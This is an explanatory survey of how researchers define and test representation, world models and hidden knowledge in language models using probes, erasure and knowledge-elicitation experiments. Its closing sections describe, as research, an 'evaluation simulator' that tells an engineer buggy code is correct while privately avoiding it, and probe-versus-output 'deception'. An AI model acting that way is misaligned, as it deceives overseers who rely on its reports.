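In machine learning, people call any hidden state a representation. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses the word as philosophers of cognitive science do, for a state that helps to explain what a system does. In one of its invented examples, the language model BERT wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. For this explanation to make sense, something in the model must stand for a word's part of speech, and it must be possible for it to be incorrect.

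Harding divides a model in two at some layer. The lower part turns an input s into a hidden state h(s), and the upper part turns h(s) into an output. A task D is a set of inputs together with a way of scoring the outputs, and h(D) is the collection of hidden states for those inputs. She suggests that h(D) represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

- **Information.** h(D) bears information about Z.
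- **Use.** The system uses this information to perform D.
- **Misrepresentation.** For some input s in D, h(s) could at least in principle misrepresent Z.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and not as a strict definition.

A researcher can check the first criterion by testing whether a probe succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on. Harding points out that a single hidden state carries no information by itself, because information depends on how the states vary with the inputs. The state at "Eiffel Tower" carries information about Paris only because the states at "Colosseum" and "Big Ben" differ from it in a regular way.

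To test for use, the researcher changes h(s) so that it carries less information about Z, then checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the upper layers read a hidden state, so Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe less certain. Roughly, a plausible probe is a successful one that is linear and no larger than it needs to be. h(s) may also carry information about other properties, so a change that removes the tower's city might remove its country as well. The researcher should therefore check that probes for other properties still make the same predictions.

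The third criterion is meant to explain mistakes. According to Harding, a state misrepresents a property when it leads the upper layers, working in their usual way, to treat the input as having a label it doesn't have. Carrying information may not be enough to allow for this. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state can carry the information that p only if p is true, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that representation must then involve more than carrying information, because otherwise nothing could misrepresent. Sentences clearly can misrepresent, and *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", which is about the world and therefore true or false depending on how the world is. A hidden state that stood for the same fact should also be capable of being false.

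### Yetman's alternative

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that he thinks are jointly sufficient, though he leaves open whether they are necessary. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if

1. R carries information about z,
2. S can exploit this information,
3. exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z, and
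4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior.

His main example is a map of Toronto. If you could only use it to mop up spilled milk, you couldn't exploit the information it carries about the streets. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but nothing a traveller does relates to ink, so for her the map doesn't represent the ink. "Robust" means that the behavior would survive small changes in circumstances, including changes that never happen.

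Successful behavior doesn't show that a representation produced it. Yetman describes a woman driving home from work whose partner asks her to collect the children from school, a trip she has never made from there. If she arrives home with the children, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or turned right at every corner. To find out, we would have to look at how she did it, which for a language model means probing and intervening on its hidden states. If an intervention doesn't change the model's answer, the model may still have been using the state, because a second mechanism may be enough to produce the same answer.

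Yetman's account is close to Harding's, but her criteria always yield a claim of the form "S represents Z in task D", and he thinks that tying the claim to a task gives up too much explanatory power. Having a map of Toronto helps explain why you can get from any point in the city to any other, not only why you can walk from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

Yetman also drops the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent, because he rejects the idea that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. A driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well if she stays on them. Someone who holds an excellent map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Yetman adds that knowledge can't be false, and that nobody would conclude from this that knowledge isn't representational.

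These examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but Harding can accept that. She requires only that error be possible, and she says that an incorrect representation will typically, though not always, make performance worse. The highway map meets her criterion, since it is wrong about the side streets. A state that amounts to knowledge is true, but it is still the kind of state that could have been false. Yetman's argument is stronger if his point is that researchers don't need a separate test for misrepresentation, since a state that carries imperfect information and guides behavior will presumably be wrong sometimes.

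### Testing the Eiffel Tower

Suppose that researchers can decode a landmark's city from a model's hidden states, and that removing this information ruins its completions of sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Suppose also that for Blackpool Tower, which looks rather like the Eiffel Tower, a probe decodes "Paris" from the hidden state and the model answers "Paris", but the model answers "Blackpool" when the researchers correct the state. By Harding's criteria, these states represent a landmark's city in the task of completing such sentences. If the model doesn't use them when it plans a trip, they don't represent the city in that task.

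Yetman wants to say whether the states represent the city at all, without naming a task. The model's behavior should then depend on them in a range of situations where the tower's location matters, such as reworded questions, directions and travel plans. Completing one kind of sentence seems too narrow. However, he accepts that robustness depends on what we want to explain. If we want to explain why Saul is so good at making friends, it doesn't matter that he can't befriend a jellyfish. A researcher who only wants to explain sentence completions could therefore call the model's behavior robust within that range. Whether the states represent the city would then depend on a task again, because the researcher's choice of what to explain determines which task counts.

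Even if the states represent something, they might not represent where the tower stands. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers hidden states whose relations to each other mirror relations in the world, as when the states for nearby cities are close together. Such correspondences are easy to find, and some are coincidences, so he counts them as representing the world only if the model is causally sensitive to the relations between its states and the match with the world helps explain the model's success.

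There is some evidence for the first of these. Williams describes an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model got from a country to its capital by adding a particular list of numbers to a hidden state. Adding the same list to the state for another country pushed the model towards that country's capital, although this had no effect in 37% of cases.

The second requirement is harder to settle because it depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that few people have heard the news. In that case, a hidden state that leads a model to answer "Warsaw" misrepresents the capital if success means stating facts, but correctly represents what people are likely to write if success means predicting text.

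Williams suggests asking what kind of success shaped the model's behavior during training. Training on next-token prediction rewards likely words, whether or not they are true, while training on human ratings may support a different description of the task. Raters probably prefer true answers, but they too would keep rewarding "Paris" until they heard about Lyon. Williams concludes that a model trained only on text could in principle represent the world, and that researchers have to investigate case by case.

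Real experiments raise similar doubts about what a state represents. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that information about whether a sentence is coherent is weak or absent when a language model begins processing it and grows over the layers. In layers 17 and 18, this information predicts especially well how the model will classify the sentence. The author still does not claim that the model represents impossibility. The model often labels different kinds of incoherence as "paradox", so the state may represent something vaguer, such as the difficulty of giving a sentence an ordinary reading.

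### A formal definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define mathematically what it takes for a network to contain a model of something outside it. They start with a world W and an observation function α, which turns a state of the world into data X. For a language model, α covers everything that happens between the facts and the text, including people noticing things and writing about them, and the definition doesn't require anyone to be able to write α down.

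The network is a function f from the data X to outputs Y. Li and colleagues split it into two stages, f = f₂ ∘ f₁. The first stage, f₁, turns the data into a hidden state in a space Z, and the second, f₂, turns the hidden state into an output.

They then add a simplified picture of the world, M, and two functions that lead to it. The function φ₁ goes from the world W straight to M, and g goes from the hidden state to M. The hidden state contains a world model if

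φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

This means both routes from the world to M give the same result. The table shows what the symbols stand for in their paper's example of a network trained on Amazon reviews and in the landmark case.

| Symbol | Product reviews | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world in which people write reviews, including their feelings | The world in which people write about landmarks |
| α | Writing and collecting reviews | Writing a sentence about a landmark |
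| X | The text of a review | The sentence |
| f₁ | The network's intermediate calculations | The model's lower layers |
| Z | The activity of the neurons | The hidden state at the landmark's name |
| g | Reading off a single neuron | A linear probe |
| M | The writer's sentiment | Latitude and longitude |
| φ₁ | A person's judgment of the sentiment | Looking the landmark up in an atlas |
| f₂ | The final calculations | The model's upper layers |
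| Y | The next character | The next token |

One route is to look up the Eiffel Tower's coordinates in an atlas, which gives about 48.9° north and 2.3° east. The other starts with a sentence about the tower. The lower layers compute a hidden state from the sentence, and the probe computes two numbers from that state. The equation holds if the two routes agree for every landmark. Li and colleagues expect only approximate agreement, which they take as evidence of a world model that partly explains the network's behavior. For example, the network trained on Othello moves has an internal board but also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

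Both g and φ₁ have to be simple. Without this restriction, we could choose any g and define φ₁ as the result, so every network would contain a world model. A very complicated g might also do the computation we attribute to the network, which is the worry behind control tasks. φ₁ may be simple enough if a person can understand and describe it.

The definition concerns what happens inside a network. A program could play tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, and Li and colleagues don't think it would help to say that such a program had a model of the game. The definition also provides a standard of error, because a hidden state is wrong wherever its probe's output differs from the atlas, although the researcher chose the atlas as the standard.

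### Learned, emergent and causal

Some world models that meet this definition are still uninteresting, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. A world model is **learned** if no function h from X to M, as simple as g, satisfies h = g ∘ f₁. If such an h existed, it could get the same result directly from the data, and we would learn nothing about what the network did by finding the model in its hidden state.

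They warn that data can contain a surprising amount of information. If you count how often pairs of words appear near each other in a large body of text, simple linear operations on the counts will recover rough versions of relations such as the one between a country and its capital. "Eiffel Tower" presumably appears near "Paris" and "Seine" more often than "Colosseum" does, so the counts already encode some geography. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that linear probes could read places and dates from the hidden states of language models. Li and colleagues say more work would be needed to show that this world model is learned.

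It isn't obvious how to apply the condition to a language model, because its input is a short piece of text rather than a table of counts. If the input had a separate slot for each landmark's name, a linear function could list the right coordinates, so no model of those landmarks would count as learned. A fairer comparison would test both readers on landmarks that neither had seen. Li and colleagues suggest another check: replace f₁ with a random function and see whether an equally simple probe can still recover M.

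A world model is **emergent** if the output doesn't already contain it, meaning that no simple function h from Y to M satisfies h ∘ f₂ = g. It is unsurprising to find sentiment in the hidden states of a network that labels the sentiment of a text, or to find "Paris" in a hidden state just before the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Finding "Paris" while the model is answering a question about the tower's height would be more interesting.

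Neither condition guarantees that the model matters to the network. A hidden state might consist of two parts, with a perfect map of the world in the first, while f₂ reads only the second. A world model is **causally complete** if it determines the whole output, so that f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g for some function φ₂. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find such a model in ChatGPT. For an ordinary **causal** world model, it is enough to predict some aspect A of the output. With h now standing for the function that picks out this aspect, the condition is

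h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

and the aspect must vary, since anyone can predict something that never changes.

For example, in 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on Amazon reviews to predict the next character, and found that one neuron was an excellent guide to whether a review was positive or negative. They then fixed the neuron's value while the network was writing. Human readers judged the text negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. The neuron affects the sentiment of what the network writes, but it doesn't determine the next character, so it doesn't fully explain the output. A later paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction, but Li and colleagues consider that paper's results unclear.

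Finally, a world model may be **local**, working only for some states of the world. For example, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas (2021) gave language models descriptions of a series of actions in a very simple setting and decoded the resulting situation from the hidden states. Even in the best case, they recovered the complete situation only 53.8% of the time. There is no evidence that this model of the situation helps explain how the system handles other kinds of text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

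### How high different fields set the bar

Researchers who disagree about whether a state represents something may just be using different standards. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts these standards into three levels.

At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, so your heart rate represents your excitement. This usage is common in machine learning, but it doesn't allow for a state to represent something incorrectly. Someone who puts on glasses that shift the image may reach to the wrong side of a cup, although her visual system carries just as much information about the cup's position as before.

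Level 2 requires the information to be useful for some goal, or to be in a format that the system could use. Neuroscientists often work at this level, for example when they use a linear probe to decode an object's category from a monkey's brain activity. Level 3 requires the system to actually use the state. Philosophers tend to insist on this, and so do some neuroscientists, for example when they show that stimulating an area of a monkey's brain changes the monkey's judgments about motion. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have increasingly moved to Level 3. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asks authors to say whether they claim that a feature is decodable or that the model uses it.

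When Baker and colleagues presented their levels at a conference in 2024, they asked visitors to mark the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. Some marked a lower level for their publications than for their thinking, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers suspect more than their published evidence can support.

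Baker and colleagues don't consider Level 3 better than the others. Someone who has memorized a foreign phrase without understanding it can't yet do much with it, but it may become useful as she learns the language. Level 2 can include both this phrase and the map on Flint's ship, but Level 3 leaves them out.

### Which criteria suit which reading

All three levels fit the tool reading, since either a researcher or the model itself can use a state. Harding's reference to a task fits this reading too, because we normally judge a tool by how well it does a particular job. The causal world models of Li and colleagues also fit, even when they are local.

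Harding's notion of misrepresentation doesn't require an agent. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty misrepresents the amount of fuel, though nobody thinks the gauge is trying to get it right. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) uses a stricter notion, which comes closer to requiring an agent: the system's own organization must treat the error as a failure, whatever an outside observer thinks.

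Yetman's requirement of robust behavior also leans towards the agent reading, since success at one task isn't enough to meet it. But he and Harding both write about states inside a system, and Yetman explicitly leaves open whether such states count as knowledge or belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a state can carry information about the world without being a belief, because beliefs, unlike mere stores of information, are supposed to be true.

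In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. The first two correspond roughly to Harding's criteria of information and use. Coherence requires a model's beliefs to fit together, and uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the last two have no counterpart in Harding's account of how models represent linguistic properties.

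The two readings differ most clearly on coherence. A model might have one hidden state that encodes the Eiffel Tower's location as Paris and guides its answers to geography questions, and another that encodes it as Rome and guides the travel plans it writes. Each state could meet Harding's criteria for its own task, and each could belong to a local world model. Those definitions don't require the two states to agree, but a traveller who knew where the tower was would not rely on both.

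## Can a model know an answer that it does not give?

A language model may answer a question wrongly even when a probe can pick out the right answer from its hidden states. Researchers have reported many such cases, and some conclude that the model knows more than its answers show. To support that conclusion, they have to show that the knowledge comes from the model and not from the probe, and that their tests gave the model a fair chance to answer correctly.

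### Why probes and outputs disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of getting a yes-or-no answer from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early language models. The first is to take the answer to which the model gives the higher probability. The second is to train a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, then take the answer that the probe rates higher. In the paper's example, when the model is asked whether Sting is a police officer, it gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the probe gives "yes" a 90% chance of being wrong.

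The probes were more accurate on all three sets of questions they tried. For GPT-J the advantage was less than one percentage point on general questions and more than twenty on a set of true and false claims. Other researchers had compared such disagreements to lying. Liu and colleagues separated three possibilities:

- **Confabulation.** The model is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
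- **Heterogeneity.** The model does better on some questions and the probe on others.
- **"Deception".** The model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. The quotation marks are theirs, because they did not think these models had any intention to deceive.

Most disagreements were of the first two kinds, and "deception" was common only on the set of true and false claims. A weighted average of the two predictions was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six cases. This would be surprising if the model's output were only a distorted version of what the probe reads.

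The comparison was also uneven, because the probe had learned from many labelled examples and the model had been given none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question-answer pairs, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets. So some of the probe's advantage came from training on the task.

### Knowledge as ranking

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of knowledge that applies equally to a model's outputs and its hidden states. The definition is based on how a model ranks all the plausible answers, because a single answer varies with the wording of the question and with chance.

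Take a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital, Paris. The plausible answers are all the names of things of the right type, here cities, and the correct ones are all the ways of naming the object, such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris". A scoring function S uses the model to give each answer a number, and a higher number means that the answer is more likely to be correct. For a question q, consider every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. Then

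K(q) = (number of pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) ÷ (number of pairs)

The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the average of K(q) over all wordings of the question. If K is 1, the model has perfect knowledge of the fact according to S. A function that scored answers at random would get about half the pairs right.

Scoring functions are external if they use only the probabilities that the model outputs, and internal if they can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

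average K for some internal function > highest average K for any external function + Δ

where Δ is a margin that rules out differences due to chance.

Suppose we ask a model which city the Basilica of Notre-Dame de Fourvière is in. The correct answers are "Lyon" and "the city of Lyon", and the incorrect ones are "Paris", "Marseille" and "Toulouse". Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives six pairs. The scores below are invented.

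| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | Yes | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| the city of Lyon | Yes | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| Paris | No | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Marseille | No | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Toulouse | No | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The model gives "Lyon" a higher output probability than "Marseille" and "Toulouse" but a lower one than "Paris", and it gives "the city of Lyon" a lower probability than all three. Output probability therefore ranks the correct answer higher in two of the six pairs, so K is 0.33. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so its K is 1. The model would usually answer "Paris", but on this definition its hidden states would still show perfect knowledge that the basilica is in Lyon.

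### What the study found

Gekhman and colleagues tested the open-weight models Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used about 1,700 questions on four relations: whom a person married, which company made a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they took the model's top answer, sampled 1,000 more and used another language model to grade them all. They added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. To save computation, they used only one wording of each question.

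The paper tests three external functions. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second adjusts this probability for the answer's length. The third, called P(True), is the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal function is a linear probe trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

The probe had a higher average K than every external function for all three models and all four relations. The average gap between the probe and the best external function was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These gaps are relative, so if the best external function ranked half the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly.

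P(True) was always the best external function, so the models were better at recognizing correct answers than at producing them. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The two correct and four incorrect answers formed eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Output probability ranked three of these pairs correctly, P(True) five and the probe all eight.

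For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

### How much of the knowledge belongs to the probe?

Gekhman and colleagues kept the probe's 2,000 training questions separate from the test questions. For questions about marriage, they also made sure that nobody was the subject of a training question and the answer to a test question, or the reverse. The information about the couples in the test set must therefore have come from the model.

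The probe learned to recognize correct answers from hidden states, but it might also have learned an easier task, detecting whether the model knows the answer at all. That could work because right answers tend to come from questions the model can answer. To prevent this shortcut, the researchers trained the probe mostly on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with an incorrect one sampled from the same model. They also compared answers only within a question, so detecting that a question was easy could not raise K.

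A different shortcut is to detect which answers the model assigns high probability, since the correct answers in the training set were the model's first choices. This can't explain the most striking cases, in which the correct answer was so improbable that the model never produced it.

A perfect K is weaker evidence of knowledge than it sounds, because it requires only that the correct answers score higher than the incorrect ones. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% chance of being correct and "Volvo" an 8% chance. Both answers were correct, but both probabilities were below 50%, and K was 1 only because BMW and the other incorrect answers scored lower still. Someone who thought every suggested answer was probably wrong would hardly say she knew the right one, even if she found it the least implausible.

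The definition also requires comparing the probe with every possible external function, whereas the study tested three. The gap might shrink if a better prompt brought out knowledge that P(True) missed, or widen with a better probe.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a case in which most of the apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 problems in which it had to say whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions followed, but the model answered "yes" every time and so scored 50%. A linear probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

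They then measured how much the model favoured "yes" over "no" on each problem. This margin tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid, and it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. The margin was always above zero, so the model always answered "yes". When they raised the cut-off from zero to a value fitted on other problems, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe did only slightly better than the output, at 0.989 against 0.980.

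This result undermines studies that compare a probe only with a model's final answers. It doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on how the scores for a question are ranked, and raising or lowering them all by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. The problems were artificial logic exercises, so the remaining gap may differ in size for facts about books and marriages.

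When Villuri and colleagues let models write their conclusions freely, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted a 4-billion-parameter model's correctness better than its hidden states did. This happened because the models often failed by writing fragments. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists answer length, cues in the question and accidental correlations in the data among the known confounders in this kind of research. Gekhman and colleagues asked for short names, which reduces cues such as length and format but doesn't eliminate them.

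A probe may also detect something that isn't specific to the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes used the model's own hidden states, and others used those of a different model given the same question. Overall, the two kinds did about equally well, which suggests that they mostly detected how hard the question was. On about 80% of factual questions, the models were either both right or both wrong, so one model's hidden states could substitute for the other's.

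Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Probes on the model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematical ones. A model's hidden states therefore seem to reveal something about its own memory, but much less than a probe's raw accuracy suggests. The ranking test is better evidence of hidden facts, because predicting that a model will fail is different from identifying the right answer.

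If a probe had to be retrained to recognize correct answers in each subject, more of its success would be due to its training rather than to the model's knowledge. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task often fail on others, and that probes for different tasks rely on nearly unrelated directions in the hidden states. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found better transfer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four relations, so their results don't show whether it would recognize correct answers about anything else.

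These studies support a modest version of the claim that a model can know an answer it does not give. The hidden states of the three models contained information about particular facts that three reasonable ways of reading the output did not recover. Recovering it required a probe to recognize correct answers and a list of candidates from the researchers.

### Encoding and recall

A model may also fail to give an answer because the question doesn't prompt it well enough. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) look for stored facts without examining the model's hidden states, so they can study commercial models whose hidden states are not public. They compare a fact the model never stored to an empty shelf, and a stored fact it can't retrieve to a lost key.

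Researchers built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, they gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article up to the words "along with bassist" and let it continue. They also gave it the same passage followed by a direct question. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on at least one task.

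To test whether the model knows the fact, it is asked four questions without the passage, two in the direction of the original text and two reversed. It must be right more than half the time on each of the four. The model answers both with and without thinking, which here means writing intermediate text before it answers. Encoding is always tested without thinking, so that a model can't pass by working the answer out from other facts.

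The combinations give five profiles. "Known" in the table means that the model passes on all four questions.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

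Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and graded more than four million answers. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without thinking, they still did not know between a quarter and a third of them. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts it had not encoded. This difference suggests that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored, since guessing or reasoning out the answer would depend less on having stored it.

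Larger models encoded more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures became more common. Obscure facts were harder to recall than popular ones, even when the model had encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the obscure ones.

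The definitions account for some of the gap between encoding and knowing. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks to encode a fact but all four to know it, so a model that is equally good at every task will appear to encode more than it knows. The passage may also help a model to guess. The researchers tried to choose facts that can't be guessed, but they didn't inspect what each model had read. *LUMOS* (2026) criticizes research on models' knowledge for rarely checking what models have read, whether the research relies on behaviour or on hidden states. The definitions are less able to explain the contrast between popular and obscure facts, because the same definitions applied to both.

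Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might draw out hidden knowledge, meaning facts that seem accessible only from inside the model. Sampling 1,000 answers, as in *Inside-Out*, doesn't rule this out, because every answer responds to the same prompt.

### How thinking helps a model to remember

Thinking can help a model answer a question that takes no steps of reasoning, such as who formed a band, though it isn't obvious why. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models in which thinking can be turned on or off, and sampled up to 100 answers per question. With thinking on, the models gave correct answers that they almost never gave with it off. In some cases, the share of questions with at least one correct answer nearly doubled.

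Part of the benefit of thinking came from extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of one set of hard questions correctly without thinking, and 26.2% when its thoughts were replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Each additional token gives the model another pass through its layers before it has to answer. More filler helped only up to a point, and never as much as real thinking.

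The content of the thoughts also mattered. With thinking off, the model gave the wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then removed the statement about the tenth king from the list and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. It again answered correctly, although filler of similar length didn't help. Recalling related facts seems to make the missing one easier to retrieve.

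The method is risky because the model may invent the related facts. On the same set of hard questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the model's reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this difference might arise because harder questions lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

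Models don't necessarily use reasoning well to recall what they know without further training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling models to think step by step improved recall, even in models that already think by default, and that reinforcement learning could teach them to recall more.

### Can training make a model say what it knows?

In all these experiments the researchers could look up the right answer. The problem is harder when a model knows something that nobody can check. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu used the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of training a system to report what it believes, including about matters its developers can't observe.

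Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the problem a mathematical form. They describe the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and assume that the AI system has its own model of how these variables are related. If someone asks about a variable Y, the answer y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the value that the system considers most probable given what it observes:

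P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations) for every other value ŷ

where the probabilities come from the system's own model. A football referee who trusts an assistant's mistaken report and calls a player offside is honest but not truthful.

Suppose developers train a system to say whether code is correct, and an engineer grades its answers. One system might report its own best guess. Another, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, would report its prediction of what the engineer will think. As long as the engineer is always right and the system can tell whether the code works, both give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The first system then answers "incorrect" and the evaluation simulator answers "correct".

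The impossibility theorem follows from this ambiguity. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in a situation outside it, and that the training method could produce any system that performs optimally in training. The evaluation simulator is one such system, so perfect feedback can't guarantee an honest system. A second theorem covers an evaluator who makes predictable mistakes during training. A system must then reproduce those mistakes to perform optimally, so every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

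The title is stronger than the first theorem, which shows only that this kind of training can't guarantee honesty. An honest system may still be possible, and even likely. The assumption of indifference matters because real training methods may favour some solutions over others that score equally well, for example because they are easier to learn. That tendency might favour honesty if reporting a belief is simpler than simulating an evaluator, but we can't take this for granted.

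Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables and understand questions in the same way. The problem might be harder in practice, since an advanced system might have no concept that matches the question. And they assume that the system has beliefs, which defenders of the agent reading would want to establish first.

The result concerns training that depends only on a system's behaviour, so it leaves open whether developers could do better by using its hidden states. But they would face a similar ambiguity. A probe learns from examples that people have labelled. If the labels are always right, a direction that tracks what the model believes will fit them as well as one that tracks what the labellers would say. Developers would need other evidence that the probe had found the model's belief, such as how the model uses that direction.

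### A fact that is stored but never spoken

On the tool reading, it matters little that the model never gives the answer, as long as somebody can use the stored information. In *Inside-Out*, the three models' top answers were correct 21.2% of the time on average. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers also added the correct answer wherever the model had failed to produce it, but that step requires already knowing the answer. The hidden states are therefore fairly good for checking answers but poor for finding them. The model itself might not use the information that the probe reads.

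The agent reading is stricter. A direct question is the most obvious occasion for using a fact, so a model that fails to give the answer in 1,000 attempts has failed the easiest test. But if the model later retrieves the answer after some reasoning and uses it correctly, a defender of the agent reading can excuse the earlier failure as a lapse of memory, like that of a person who can't produce a name she would recognize at once. The defender can't use this excuse if only a probe has ever revealed the fact, and on this reading the model doesn't know it.

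Withholding an answer is different from failing to find it. A person who keeps a secret knows it, and we may discover this if she acts on it when she thinks nobody is watching. An evaluation simulator could likewise know that an engineer's code contains a bug. If it told the engineer that the code was correct but avoided running it in its own work, that behaviour would be evidence that it knew about the bug despite its answer.

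## Does a model use what it encodes when the task changes?

When a probe can decode information from a hidden state, researchers can erase or alter that information to test whether the model uses it. The result applies mainly to the task they tested, since a model might use a representation for one task but not for another.

### Erasing and rewriting

Suppose a linear probe reads a landmark's city from a few directions in the hidden state. To erase the city, a researcher makes all landmarks alike along those directions. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, write this step as

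h ← h − P(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the average hidden state and P keeps only the part of a list of numbers that lies along the probe's directions. One round is rarely enough, because the same information may also lie along other directions. They therefore train a new probe on what is left, erase again, and repeat. As a control, they remove an equally large piece along random directions, since any damage might lower a model's accuracy. Only the extra harm from erasing the chosen directions counts as evidence of use.

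The best-known case of rewriting a model's hidden state is Kenneth Li and colleagues' work on an Othello network. In Othello a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on the whole board, which the network was never shown. The researchers picked a square, adjusted the hidden state until their probe's output for that square changed to the other colour, and then ran the remaining layers. The network's predicted moves largely matched the legal moves on the altered board. This held even for boards that no real game could produce, for which the network can't have memorized the right moves.

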